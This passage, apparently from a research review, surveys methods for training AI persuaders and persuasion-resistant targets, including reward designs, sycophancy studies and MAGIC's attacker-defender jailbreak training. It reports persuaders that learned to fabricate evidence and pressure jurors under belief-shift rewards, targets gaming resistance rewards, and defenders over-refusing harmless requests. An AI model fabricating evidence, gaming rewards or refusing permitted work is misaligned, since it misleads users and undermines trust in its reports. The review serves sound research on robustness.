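| Qwen2.5-3B, ToMAP | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | 10.1 | 7.9 | 19.2 |
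| Llama-3.2-3B, reinforcement learning only | 19.0 | 17.7 | 28.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ToMAP | 23.8 | 18.9 | 30.4 |

Transfer is less reliable here than in *Learning to Persuade*. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the Qwen persuader worse against Phi-4, and ToMAP only brought it back to about where it started. The Llama persuader improved against all three targets. Both persuaders trained against the same opponent, so transfer depends on the persuader as well as the target.

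Predicting objections did not help by itself. A Qwen persuader trained with the list of objections, but without the classifier's predictions of which ones the target held, moved its training target by 11.9 points, less than reinforcement learning alone. Adding those predictions, as ToMAP does, raised the shift to 19.2 points. Asking the target directly instead of using the classifier gave only slightly more, 19.4 points.

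### Rewarding each turn

If a persuader argues over several turns and the target gives in on the sixth, an outcome reward gives every message the same credit, including any that hurt the persuader's case. PROBE-RPO, the method in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, measures the target's attitude after every turn. The scenarios are conversations about decisions, such as whether the head of a critical care unit will adopt a new sepsis protocol.

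After each reply by the target, the experimenters copy the conversation and put three yes-or-no questions to the copy. They ask whether the persuader has understood the target's worries, whether it is being persuasive, and whether the target has become more open to the proposal. The experimenters read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" from the target's output and then discard the copy, so the measurement never enters the dialogue. With $K = 3$ questions, the belief after turn $t$ and the reward for that turn are

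$$B_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(p^{\text{yes}}_{t,k} - p^{\text{no}}_{t,k}\big), \qquad r_t = \frac{B_t - B_{t-1}}{2}.$$

When the rewards are summed over a conversation, the intermediate values cancel and leave $(B_T - B_0)/2$, where $T$ is the last turn, so the persuader cannot collect more reward by prolonging the conversation. The larger reward comes from the outcome: +3 for full acceptance, +1 for conditional acceptance, −1 for no decision and −3 for rejection. A judge model's assessment of the persuader's strategy adjusts this reward by up to two points.

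On 120 new scenarios, the persuader won full acceptance in 52.5 percent of conversations, compared with 5.0 percent before training and 35.8 percent for a version trained without rewards for each turn. These rewards also made most dead groups usable for training. Even when all four conversations in a group end without a decision, the target has usually moved closer to acceptance in some than in others, and the persuader can learn from that difference.

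The weight on these rewards has to be moderate. Doubling it cut full acceptance to 30.0 percent at best, although the targets ended up just as receptive. The experimenters found the reason by classifying the persuader's moves in each turn. Spelling out who would do what and when was the move most strongly associated with acceptance, but it had the worst association with the turn reward. Open questions about the target's concerns had the best association with the turn reward and no clear link to acceptance. A heavily weighted turn reward therefore teaches the persuader to make the target feel understood without securing acceptance.

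On a subset of 60 scenarios, the persuader reached 75 percent full acceptance with GPT-5.6 Luna and 45 percent with Claude Haiku 4.5, neither of which took part in training, compared with 52 percent with its training target. It outperformed the three untrained persuaders against both of the new models. However, the targets had no correct answer to defend, so their acceptance of a reasonable proposal doesn't show that they would give up a fact.

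The same idea could help with factual questions. The experimenter could reward the persuader for raising the probability that the target gives to the wrong option, even when the target's final choice stays the same. That would provide a training signal against a target like GPT-4o-mini, which almost never changes its answer at first, provided the experimenter can read its probabilities.

### Learning which strategy to use

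Ju and colleagues trained their persuader by preference optimization instead. They represent each fact as a subject, a relation and an object (France, capital, Paris) and have the persuader argue for a false object, such as Lyon. Each training pair contains a successful message and a failed one that use different psychological strategies, so the persuader learns which strategy to use for which claim.

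Facts without such a contrast yield no pairs, just as a GRPO group provides no training signal when all its attempts earn the same reward. But GRPO samples new attempts from the current persuader at every step, whereas this persuader chooses among strategies that someone has already written, so it is less likely to discover a new one.

### Training against varied targets

A persuader that trains against one target learns what works on that target. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) vary the target in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*. Their setting is the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, whose published trials run from 1674 to 1913. The persuader plays the prosecution, and the target plays a court that reports its estimated probability that the defendant is guilty.

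They draw the variation from mathematical models of how people revise their beliefs. An ideal reasoner follows Bayes' rule. A conservative one stops partway between its old belief and the Bayesian answer. In a model due to the economist David Grether, the weight on the old belief and the weight on the new evidence can both be wrong. For a choice between guilty and innocent, it can be written as

$$\text{new odds} = (\text{likelihood ratio})^{\beta} \times (\text{old odds})^{\alpha},$$

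where the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the defendant is guilty. Bayes' rule is the case $\alpha = \beta = 1$. Suppose the old odds are even and the evidence is four times as probable under guilt. A Bayesian court then puts the chance of guilt at 80 percent. A court with $\beta = 0.5$ underreacts to evidence and arrives at 67 percent.

Large language models could follow such rules from a prompt, but small ones could not, so Cheng and colleagues trained small models to follow them. Persuaders that practised against a mixture of these decision-makers moved beliefs by 2.5 to 12 percent more than persuaders that had practised only against Bayesian ones, even when the opponent was GPT-5-mini. This modest improvement comes from varying how the target weighs evidence, which is only one of the ways targets differ.

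The target's starting belief also affects what the persuader learns. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used the same trials to train persuaders against either a neutral juror, which began at a 50 percent probability of conviction, or a stubborn one, which began at 10 percent. By the end of training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 persuader invented evidence in 73 percent of its cases against the neutral juror and in nearly all its cases against the stubborn one.

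### Fabricated evidence

Fabrication is easy to detect in the Old Bailey trials because each case comes with a fixed list of evidence. The prosecutor may use only that evidence, and any other claim of evidence counts as fabricated. One case concerns the killing of Thomas Millwood in 1804, during a ghost scare in Hammersmith. The record describes the rumours, and a relative testified that she had warned Millwood about his white clothing. The claims that the auditing model flagged as fabricated included one that no one had reported seeing a phantom that night.

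Wei and colleagues rewarded the persuader for the change in the juror's belief over three turns, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. They never told it to deceive. Before training, the smaller of their two main persuaders raised the stubborn juror's probability of conviction from 10 percent to about 59 percent. After 100 training steps, it raised that probability to about 96 percent. Fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The persuader also pressed the juror more often to change its mind, with phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief". Fabrication also increased in two settings where the persuader had not been trained, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

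The reward favoured effective strategies, whether or not they were honest. In 8,800 conversations, Wei and colleagues measured how strongly each of 42 strategies was associated with the juror's final belief, after allowing for the case, the prompt and the persuader. Misrepresentation, false information and pressure on the juror's beliefs ranked near the top, but so did some legitimate strategies, including logical appeals. The persuader could learn whichever effective strategy it found first, and inventing evidence takes less skill than finding the best argument in a given record.

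Some of the fabrication may not have been deliberate. Wei and colleagues showed the persuader its own fabricated claims next to the evidence and asked whether they were true. As training went on, it judged more of them to be true, and it did worse when asked in the role of prosecutor than when asked outside the conversation. Further training on this task made it nearly perfect at spotting fabrications, but it used about as many illegitimate strategies as before.

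A penalty worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each illegitimate strategy that the auditing model found:

$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\, r_f - 0.3 \sum_k x_k,$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\mu_3$ are the juror's first and last beliefs, $r_f$ is the formatting score, and $x_k$ is 1 if the persuader used strategy $k$. Three such strategies cost as much as the largest possible shift in the stubborn juror's belief can earn. The number of these strategies per case fell by more than half. The persuaders also learned less about persuading. Their effect on the juror grew by about a quarter, whereas the reward without a penalty had increased it by three quarters for the smaller model and had more than doubled it for the larger one. Starting from 614 honest conversations, written by GPT-5.4-mini, improved both results. The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion.

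The same Qwen model served as the juror, applied the penalty and counted the strategies afterwards. Some of the decline could therefore come from fabrications that this model does not detect.

A developer training a target to resist persuasion should not necessarily use an honest persuader. Users and websites do invent citations, and a target trained without any invented citations will not learn to resist them. But an unrestricted persuader may produce little else, leaving the target with hardly any practice against subtle arguments built from true statements. A penalty like the one above gives the developer some control over the mix of the two, which makes it a practical way to decide which messages belong in the set $M(q)$ of the min-max formula. One option is to train some persuaders with the penalty and others without it, although Wei and colleagues did not use their persuaders to train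 a target.

### Misuse

Whatever effect it has on the target, the procedure also produces a model that is good at misleading. Training this model takes little compute. Han and colleagues trained each persuader in a little over 22 hours (200 steps of about 400 seconds) on five professional graphics cards. *Learning to Persuade* shows that practice on an open model can carry over to a commercial one, so an attacker doesn't need access to the weights of the model they want to deceive.

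The same transfer makes a leaked persuader dangerous for longer. The developer can train its own target model to resist that persuader, but other companies' models will not have been trained against it.

Han and colleagues have made their code public and promise a controlled release of the models, with guidelines that discourage malicious use. They also say that people should know when an AI is trying to persuade them and be able to opt out. Guidelines do little to restrain someone who runs the code independently. A developer that trains a persuader only for defence can guard against misuse more effectively by keeping the persuader's weights private and releasing only the hardened target.

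### Does the skill carry over to people?

None of these experiments tested a trained persuader on people, so it is unknown whether the training makes a persuader more convincing to them. The closest evidence comes from Han and colleagues, who checked their targets' reported attitudes by having experts read 100 conversations and infer the target's final opinion on the five-point scale. The experts' ratings matched the target's own report 78 percent of the time. This suggests that the target's ratings reflect what it said in the conversation, but the experts were judging someone else's reaction, so it doesn't show that the arguments would have convinced them.

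Some tactics that work on models will probably work on people too. Han and colleagues cite studies in which language models changed people's attitudes, and people also defer to apparent experts and can rarely check every reference. But a tactic that wins against a model may exploit something peculiar to models. Cheng and colleagues found that large models come fairly close to Bayesian updating by default, whereas people depart from it systematically. A persuader trained only against models may therefore be poorly adapted to how people respond to evidence.

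## Rewarding the target for resisting and for accepting correction

When training a target against a trained persuader, the developer must decide which responses to reward. Giving a point each time the target keeps a correct answer rewards resistance, but the target can earn every point by never changing an answer.

Suppose a target answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and a persuader then argues against every answer. Its arguments are misleading when the answer is correct and corrective when the answer is wrong. Target A never changes an answer, so it ends with 70 right. Target B gives in to 20 percent of the misleading arguments and 80 percent of the corrective ones, so it keeps 56 correct answers, fixes 24 wrong ones, and ends with 80 right. If the reward measures only resistance to misleading arguments, A scores 100 percent and B scores 80 percent, so training would favor the less accurate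 target.

B's advantage depends on where the two targets started. Let $p$ be the share of questions a target first answers correctly, $k$ the share of those answers it abandons, and $c$ the share of its wrong answers it corrects. Its accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = (1-p)\,c - p\,k,$$

which is positive when $p < c/(c+k)$. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, calls this a break-even rule. For target B the threshold is $0.8/(0.8+0.2)$, or 80 percent. If both targets had started with 90 right answers, B would have lost 18 and gained 8, and A would have finished ahead.

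Lee measured these rates on four open models with up to 8 billion parameters. The challenge was "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", with no argument. On general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-4B started at about 66 percent accuracy. With up to 1,024 tokens to reply, it abandoned 13.6 percent of its correct answers, corrected 43.2 percent of its wrong ones and gained 5.7 points. When Lee cut the reply off at 96 tokens, the model abandoned only 8.4 percent but corrected only 12.3 percent, and its accuracy did not improve. So the short replies would score higher on resistance, although the long ones left the model more accurate.

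### Scoring the final answer against the truth

The alternative is to give the target 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, whatever it said first and whichever side the persuader took. If a share $\lambda$ of the conversations contain misleading persuasion and the rest corrective persuasion, the average reward is

$$\lambda(1-k) + (1-\lambda)\,c.$$

In the example, $\lambda$ is 0.7, so A receives a reward of 0.7 and B receives 0.8. These rewards match their accuracy, and keeping a wrong answer no longer gives an advantage.

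If all the persuasion is misleading, $\lambda$ is 1 and only the resistance reward is left. The target can also learn to do the opposite of whatever it hears. Suppose every persuader argues for the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question. A target that always picks the opposite answer scores 100 percent without knowing anything about the subject, and it will contradict a user who is right. When half the persuaders argue for the truth, this rule scores 50 percent, the same as agreeing with everyone. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes preference data built to block this shortcut. Each trivia question appears once with a user who believes a wrong answer and once with a user who believes the right one, and the preferred reply disagrees with the first user and agrees with the second.

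*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) examined a method that reduces agreement in Llama-3-8B by adjusting its internal activations while it runs. The method also made the model less willing to agree with correct statements, but it still passed a test that measured only unwanted agreement.

Mixing misleading and accurate persuaders does not help if the target can tell them apart without weighing their arguments. If the prompt labels them, or if only the misleading ones cite institutes, the target can learn to accept everything from one kind and reject everything from the other. A simple precaution is to have the same model write both kinds of message, with the same range of tactics and no label. Some differences will remain, and some should, because the target ought to notice flaws such as a false step in a calculation.

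If persuaders challenge every answer, a target that is right 90 percent of the time will mostly meet misleading arguments and can score 0.9 by ignoring every challenge. Using equal numbers of misleading and corrective conversations removes that advantage, but it also teaches the target that half of all objections are justified, which may be far from true after deployment. Choosing $\lambda$ requires judging how often users are right and how much worse it is to accept a misleading argument than to reject a valid correction, or the reverse.

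Scoring only the final answer creates another loophole. In the usual procedure, the persuader argues for the truth whenever the target's first answer is wrong. A target could therefore start with an absurd answer, accept the correction, and end up right every time. The developer can close this loophole by rewarding the first answer too, or by choosing the persuader's side before the target answers. Tan and colleagues' training data includes pairs that reward a correct first answer.

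The target also needs to be able to finish reasoning before its final answer is scored. Lee trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to predict which wrong answers the model would correct. With short replies, the same classifier also helped predict which correct answers the model would abandon, but with full replies it added nothing beyond the model's own confidence. This suggests that a model that cannot finish its reasoning has something like a single tendency to change its answer, and that training against it would make the model less likely to correct wrong answers as well as less likely to abandon correct ones.

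Describing a reward in the prompt is no substitute for training on it. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports that when language models debating one another were told they would receive a payoff for each correct answer, they did not abandon correct answers significantly less often, and in many cases did so more often.

### What happens when training covers one side or both

Tan and colleagues suggest, as future work, rewarding the target for its final accuracy after a whole persuasive dialogue. The closest experiments use preference optimization on dialogues prepared in advance. They test whether the target needs to train on both persuasion it should resist and persuasion it should accept, but they don't use a persuader that learns.

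Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) applied an early example, Persuasion-Balanced Training, to three open models in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*. Two small models debate trivia questions in branching dialogues, and the training favours replies that lead to more correct answers, with equal numbers of examples for resisting and accepting. For comparison, they trained other copies only to resist or only to accept. Half of the test set was misleading and half was corrective. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B, in percent.

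| Training | Kept a correct answer | Accepted a correction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 61.5 | 58.0 |
| Accepting only | 41.7 | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| Resisting only | 50.7 | 13.7 | 32.2 |
| Both | 80.4 | 68.7 | 74.6 |

Training this model only for resistance cut its acceptance of corrections by more than three quarters. Its resistance didn't improve either, probably because some of the three training runs produced a model that refused to answer questions. (To avoid a related problem, safety co-training penalizes a defender for refusing harmless requests.) Resistance did improve in the two smaller models, from 25.3 to 64.7 percent for Mistral-7B and from 27.1 to 54.7 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. But their acceptance of corrections fell from 65.6 to 22.4 percent and from 59.2 to 19.4 percent, respectively.

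Testing the 70-billion-parameter model only with misleading arguments would have favoured the wrong version, the one trained only to resist. That version adopted misinformation in 15.1 percent of cases, compared with 22.7 percent for the balanced version and 60.8 percent for the model before training.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also looked at what makes the balanced target change its answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, they could predict about 96 percent of its decisions from the probabilities the model gave to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident each side sounded made no significant difference. Relying on these probabilities is sensible when the model has partly learned the answer, but it helps less when the model gives the correct answer a low probability, which is when a good argument would be most useful.

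Tan and colleagues ran a larger comparison with DuET-PD, their test of persuasion toward both right and wrong answers. It uses multiple-choice questions about professional knowledge and safety, three turns of argument, and seven kinds of message, from bare repetition to appeals to evidence. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered 55.85 percent of the knowledge questions correctly at first and 27.32 percent after three turns of misleading persuasion, so it kept about half of its correct answers. It resisted misleading persuasion better on safety questions, but it accepted only 26.3 percent of corrections on them, compared with 85.3 percent on knowledge questions.

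Tan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on a mix of misleading and corrective appeals, which they call Holistic DPO (for direct preference optimization), and compared it with a resist-only version that left out the corrective appeals. The table's first three columns give their results as percentages, and the last two are calculated from them. "Final accuracy" is the share of questions the model would have right after a persuader had argued against every first answer, as in the worked example. "Equal mix" is the average of the resistance and correction rates.

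| Questions and training | First answer right | Misleading resisted | Corrections accepted | Final accuracy | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, none | 37.4 | 3.4 | 98.7 | 63.1 | 51.0 |
| Knowledge, resist-only | 36.5 | 93.4 | 14.4 | 43.2 | 53.9 |
| Knowledge, Holistic | 37.5 | 26.5 | 89.4 | 65.8 | 58.0 |
| Safety, none | 72.0 | 5.8 | 71.7 | 24.2 | 38.7 |
| Safety, resist-only | 90.0 | 99.3 | 1.2 | 89.6 | 50.3 |
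| Safety, Holistic | 89.0 | 86.0 | 70.3 | 84.3 | 78.2 |

The best-known result is on safety questions. Holistic DPO raised the share of all questions that the model still answered correctly under misleading persuasion from 4.21 to 76.54 percent, while the model continued to accept about 70 percent of corrections. Resist-only training reached 89.44 percent, but that model accepted almost no corrections.

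The gain was much smaller on knowledge questions, where accuracy under misleading persuasion rose from 1.25 to 9.93 percent and the model still abandoned almost three quarters of its correct answers. The untrained model accepted 98.7 percent of corrections, but it also accepted nearly every misleading argument. Holistic DPO made the model somewhat more selective. One possible reason the gain was larger on safety questions is that many of them share a recognizable kind of right answer, whereas a model that does not know a fact has little to check an argument against. Tan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

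The safety results also show why the mix of conversations matters. The resist-only model has the highest final accuracy because it initially gets only 10 percent of the questions wrong and so has little to gain from accepting correction. When conversations that call for resisting and for accepting correction are weighted equally, the Holistic model is far ahead. A developer who rewarded final answers on these questions without balancing the conversations could end up with a target that resists correction.

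Training a model both to resist and to accept correction does not always teach it both skills. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four open models separately on four sets of questions. Some training pairs taught the model to keep a correct answer when a user suggested a wrong one, and others taught it to correct a wrong answer when given a reference note. Training only on the pairs that taught resistance reduced caving in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, but in 9 of those 12 the model also became less responsive to evidence on at least one measure. The worst case was Llama-3.1-8B on fact verification, where caving fell by 32.9 points and correction from a reference note fell by 53.7.

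Training on both kinds together removed most of the damage in that case. Caving still fell by 26.4 points, and correction rose slightly. But in 7 of the 16 combinations, the two abilities did not both improve. Qwen3-8B did worst. It had caved least before training, and joint training made it cave more often on three of the four question sets.

To look for an explanation inside the models, Ma and colleagues ranked neurons by their contribution to each behaviour. On one question set, the two lists of 50 shared 32 to 45 neurons, depending on the model. This overlap would help explain why changing one behaviour affects the other, although it does not prove that the two must change together.

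A persuader could also exploit a gap in their messages. The user who was wrong offered only an opinion, while every reference note was true, so a target could do well by trusting anything that looks like a reference note. Trained persuaders are good at inventing such notes. Misleading conversations therefore need to include false evidence, and corrective ones should sometimes consist of a plain objection from a user who is right.

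### Questions without an agreed answer

All of this assumes that someone knows the right answer. A question such as whether governments should adopt a universal basic income has no truth label to compare with the target's final answer. A developer can leave such questions out, reward consistency, or score the reasons the target gives for changing its view.

There are good reasons to leave contested questions out of training. A label on such a question is somebody's opinion, and training on it would teach the target to defend that opinion against everyone who disagrees. Factual questions already give the target plenty of practice at spotting invented sources and faulty reasoning, and some of that skill may carry over to contested ones.

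The cost is that nobody then controls what does carry over. A target might defend a political view as firmly as the boiling point of water, or it might go on yielding to whoever argues last. The questions left out may also be the ones where models most need help. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measured whether a model's starting view predicts how that view will change as it reasons. For a rational reasoner it should not, because any foreseeable change ought to be part of the starting view already. They fitted the line

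$$\Delta b = \beta_1 b + \beta_0 + \varepsilon,$$

where $b$ is the starting belief on a scale from 0 to 1, $\Delta b$ is the change and $\varepsilon$ is the error. The score is $\beta_1$. A positive score means that the model tends to reason its way further towards what it already thought. With step-by-step reasoning, the average was 0.103 on debates from the Change My View forum and 0.037 on forecasting questions. No persuader took part, so these figures concern a model's own reasoning, but they suggest that good updating on facts does not guarantee good updating on values.

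Consistency rewards need no label, because the target's own answer without pressure serves as the standard. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) had a model answer a plain question, then trained it to give the same answer when the question came with a user's preference for a wrong option. The training made several Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to follow the user, without lowering their accuracy on plain questions. Consistency rewards also suit contested questions, because trainers can tell that a target has erred if it gives one view of basic income to a student and another to a Nobel laureate, without having to decide which view is right.

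But the method can only reinforce what the model already does, as Irpan and colleagues acknowledge. If the unpressured answer is slanted, training makes the slant harder to shift. The method also requires the developer to know which parts of a message are irrelevant. Unlike a user's job title, an argument is usually relevant. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when the narrator of a moral dilemma adds an admission of a past pattern of behaviour, a changed verdict may be a reasonable response to new information. Mohsin and colleagues avoid part of the problem by letting the unpressured answer change with the evidence in the prompt, but they had to write that evidence in advance.

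A looser consistency requirement would let the target change its view as long as the changes are not predictable. He et al. suggest using their score as a training objective for this purpose. On forecasting questions, scores further from zero went with less accurate predictions, so the score seems to track something useful. But it could not be the whole reward, because a target whose beliefs never move, like the stubborn target A, would get a perfect score of zero.

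*BASIL* (2025) instead compares a model's stated beliefs with what Bayes' rule requires, and introduces two training methods that need no labels. Its results also show a risk in rewarding coherence. When a model updates too little, a user's opinion can push its stated belief closer to the Bayesian answer for a bad reason, so a smaller error does not always mean better judgement.

Scoring reasons comes closest to what people want from a good listener, who changes position because of a strong argument and can say which one. Two targets could reach opposite conclusions and both earn a high reward. Language models can also judge arguments fairly well. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) compared a small Gemma-4 model's judgments with human ratings. On pairs where people had a strong preference and the model's choice didn't depend on the order of the arguments,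 the model agreed with people 93.3 percent of the time.

They then used that model's judgements as a reward. For each of 156 moral dilemmas from classic novels, the model wrote eight arguments from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory and compared them in pairs. Arguments that won more comparisons earned more reward. After training, the model was more decisive. On ambiguous moral choices, swapping the order of the options changed its verdict in 6.6 percent of cases, down from 14.3 percent.

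The model's judgement did not improve. In conflicts between two people, it still sided with whoever was telling the story in 44.0 percent of cases, compared with 45.3 before. It accepted the user's framing of a situation more often (7.5 percent, up from 5.2), and its accuracy at identifying the moral of a fable fell from 56.5 to 53.4 percent. The reward had favoured a style full of "must" and "should". De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts uses the easiest premise available, which is the one in the prompt.

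The experiment had no persuader and did not score reasons for changing one's mind. It also covered only one small model, with one run per condition. Still, the result is discouraging for scoring a target's reasons for changing its mind. A persuader's message already contains polished reasons, so a target could earn a high score by giving in and repeating them.

Given these drawbacks, it seems safest to reward the target only on the parts of a contested question where its answers can be judged against a standard. Whether a particular basic-income trial reduced employment is a factual question, so the developer can score the target's final answer for accuracy. On whether basic income is good policy, the developer can reward the target for giving the student and the laureate the same view when both offer the same evidence. The developer would not reward any particular response to a new moral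 argument, so how far such an argument moves the target would depend on the rest of its training.

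## Training persuader and target in turn

Once the persuader and the target each have a reward, they can train against each other. The simplest loop updates both after every exchange, but then each model learns while its opponent is changing, so what it learns in one step may be out of date in the next. Alternating training keeps one model fixed while the other learns.

1. Prepare both models. The persuader has to be willing to argue for wrong answers, and the target has to answer in a form that the scoring rule can read.
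2. Freeze the persuader and train the target. For each question, the persuader writes one message and the target gives several answers to it. The update favours the answers that score above the group's average.
3. Freeze the target and train the persuader. For each question, the persuader now writes several messages and the target answers each of them once. The update favours the messages that did better than the rest.
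4. Return to step 2 with the improved persuader, and repeat.

Only the model being trained produces a group of alternatives. In the min-max formula, step 3 improves the search for damaging messages, and step 2 adjusts the target to the messages found so far.

A model adapts only partly to its frozen opponent in a short turn, but in a long one it can adapt completely, including to habits that the opponent will lose when its own training resumes.

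### A worked case from safety training

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, February 2026) gives a detailed example of this algorithm. It trains models to refuse harmful requests, so its results are not evidence about beliefs. An attacker rewrites a request so that the defender will mishandle it, and the defender replies without seeing the attacker's reasoning. The two have separate weights. The defenders were Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, all from 2024.

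An ordinary chat model makes a poor attacker because it often refuses to rewrite a harmful request. Wen and colleagues therefore began by fine-tuning the attacker on 8,800 harmful prompts rewritten with 20 general techniques, such as role play and translation, and on 20,000 rewritten harmless prompts. For the harmful prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied reasoning that led from the original to the rewrite. The defender did not need this initial fine-tuning.

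The main training used 15,000 harmful and 15,000 harmless requests. The attacker rewrote both kinds, making the harmless ones look suspicious while keeping them harmless. The two models took turns training, switching every 15 steps, and each update compared four outputs.

A judge model, Qwen3Guard, decides whether each reply is safe and whether it is a refusal. The defender gains 1 point for a safe reply and loses 1 for an unsafe one. It also gains half a point for refusing a harmful request or engaging with a harmless one, and loses half a point for doing the opposite. Added together, the rewards are:

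| Request | Refusal | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | +1.5 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| Harmless | +0.5 | +1.5 | −0.5 |

The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, plus half a point if the attacker follows the required format or minus half a point if it doesn't. The attacker therefore earns a higher reward when the defender refuses a harmless request than when the defender helps.

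The next table gives results before and after training, in percent. WildGuardTest and WildJailbreak are collections of disguised harmful requests. The training requests came from a different part of WildJailbreak.

| Defender | Attacks that succeed, WildGuardTest | Attacks that succeed, WildJailbreak | Suspicious-looking harmless requests answered | Plain harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
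| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.5 → 2.3 | 70.1 → 19.8 | 99.2 → 96.8 | 94.0 → 94.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 22.8 → 0.9 | 58.3 → 7.6 | 100 → 94.4 | 93.6 → 88.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.7 → 1.2 | 65.9 → 14.7 | 99.2 → 96.8 | 90.8 → 93.2 |

The two smaller defenders became much harder to attack and lost little helpfulness. The largest lost more helpfulness. It refused more harmless requests, and its score on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares a model's replies with those of GPT-4 Turbo, fell from 38.1 to 31.0 percent. The smaller models' scores fell by half a point or less.

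Qwen3Guard supplied the training reward and also judged many of these tests, so some of the improvement may be specific to that judge. In a separate test with GPT-4o as the judge, Wen and colleagues attacked the 7-billion-parameter defender with five automated methods not used in its training. Training reduced the weakest method's success rate from 43.9 to 11.3 percent, but the strongest method's only from 75.0 to 54.7 percent. When attackers could spread an attack over several turns and try ten strategies for each harmful request, they still succeeded on 85.4 percent of requests, down from 94.9 percent before training.

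Wen and colleagues also removed parts of the procedure, again with the 7-billion-parameter defender.

| Training | Attacks that succeed, WildJailbreak | Suspicious-looking harmless requests answered | Plain harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 99.2 | 94.0 |
| No attacker | 12.7 | 49.6 | 99.6 |
| Attacker frozen after warm-up | 12.7 | 91.6 | 81.2 |
| Ordinary chat model as attacker | 8.0 | 87.6 | 88.8 |
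| Full procedure | 19.8 | 96.8 | 94.5 |

The full procedure let more attacks through than any of the reduced versions, but its defender could still tell harmless requests from harmful ones. The defender trained without an attacker refused half of all requests that looked suspicious. The attacker's reward may explain this difference, because the defender can no longer rely on appearances as the attacker gets better at making harmless requests look dangerous.

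The equivalent in belief training would be a correct argument that looks like manipulation, such as a true claim with a clumsy appeal to authority. A persuader rewarded for winning the target over won't write many of these, because it will argue for the truth as convincingly as it can. If its reward were opposed to the target's, as the attacker's is, it would argue for the truth in a way that puts the target off. That would give the target harder practice, but the persuader might end up writing nonsense that no reader should accept, so the developer would have to require each message to contain a sound reason.

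### The equilibrium and its safe fallback

Wen and colleagues describe the contest as a game in which the attacker moves first and the defender replies after reading the prompt. They aim for a *subgame perfect Nash equilibrium*. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. "Subgame perfect" adds that the defender must have a best reply to every possible prompt, including prompts that the attacker would never send. If $y_A$ is the prompt, $y_D$ the reply, $r_D$ the defender's reward and $\pi_D$ the defender's strategy, the condition is

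$$\pi_D^* \in \arg\max_{\pi_D(\cdot \mid y_A)} \mathbb{E}_{y_D \sim \pi_D(\cdot \mid y_A)}\big[r_D(y_A, y_D)\big] \quad \text{for every } y_A.$$

The attacker, for its part, chooses the prompts that do best against this defender.

In their theorem, a reply is safe if its reward is zero or more. Under the theorem's assumption that every prompt has a safe fallback reply, such as a refusal, every reply the defender has any chance of giving at equilibrium is safe.

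The proof proceeds one prompt at a time. The best available reply scores at least as high as the fallback, so its score is not negative. If the defender sometimes gave a lower-scoring reply, it could raise its average score by giving the best one instead, which contradicts the condition above. The defender therefore gives only top-scoring replies, all of which are safe.

The assumption holds for the rewards in this experiment, since refusing any request earns at least half a point. But the theorem describes the equilibrium, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge nobody can compute exactly for a language model. In practice, the defender trains only on prompts that its attacker writes. The 7-billion-parameter defender still gave unsafe replies to about a fifth of the WildJailbreak attacks, so according to the theorem it had not reached equilibrium.

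### Whether beliefs have a fallback

A defender can safely refuse any request without knowing anything about it, but a target that keeps its answer to a factual question is right only if that answer is correct. Taken literally, the theorem still applies to factual questions, because every question has an answer that scores well, the correct one. At equilibrium the target would then answer every question correctly, whatever anyone told it. This is true but of little use, because the target can fall back on the correct answer only if it knows it.

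"I am not sure" is a better candidate, because a target can always say it. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I am not sure" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $c$. A target that gives its answer a probability $p$ of being right expects

$$p - (1-p)\,c,$$

which is above zero when $p > c/(1+c)$. If a wrong answer costs 1, the target should answer whenever it is more than 50 percent confident, and if it costs 3, whenever it is more than 75 percent confident. The guarantee is weaker than in the theorem. A target that follows this rule will sometimes be wrong, and only its expected score is never negative, provided its confidence is accurate.

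The persuader can exploit the target's option to say "I am not sure." If the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 and a message lowers the target's confidence in Jupiter from 90 to 60 percent, the target stops answering. The user loses a correct answer even though the persuader has not convinced the target that the answer is Saturn. With opposed rewards, the persuader would learn to spread doubt, which is often easier than arguing for a particular answer. The target might then say "I am not sure" to everything, just as a defender can refuse everything. Corrective persuasion would also suffer, because a target with a wrong answer could say it is unsure instead of accepting a good correction.

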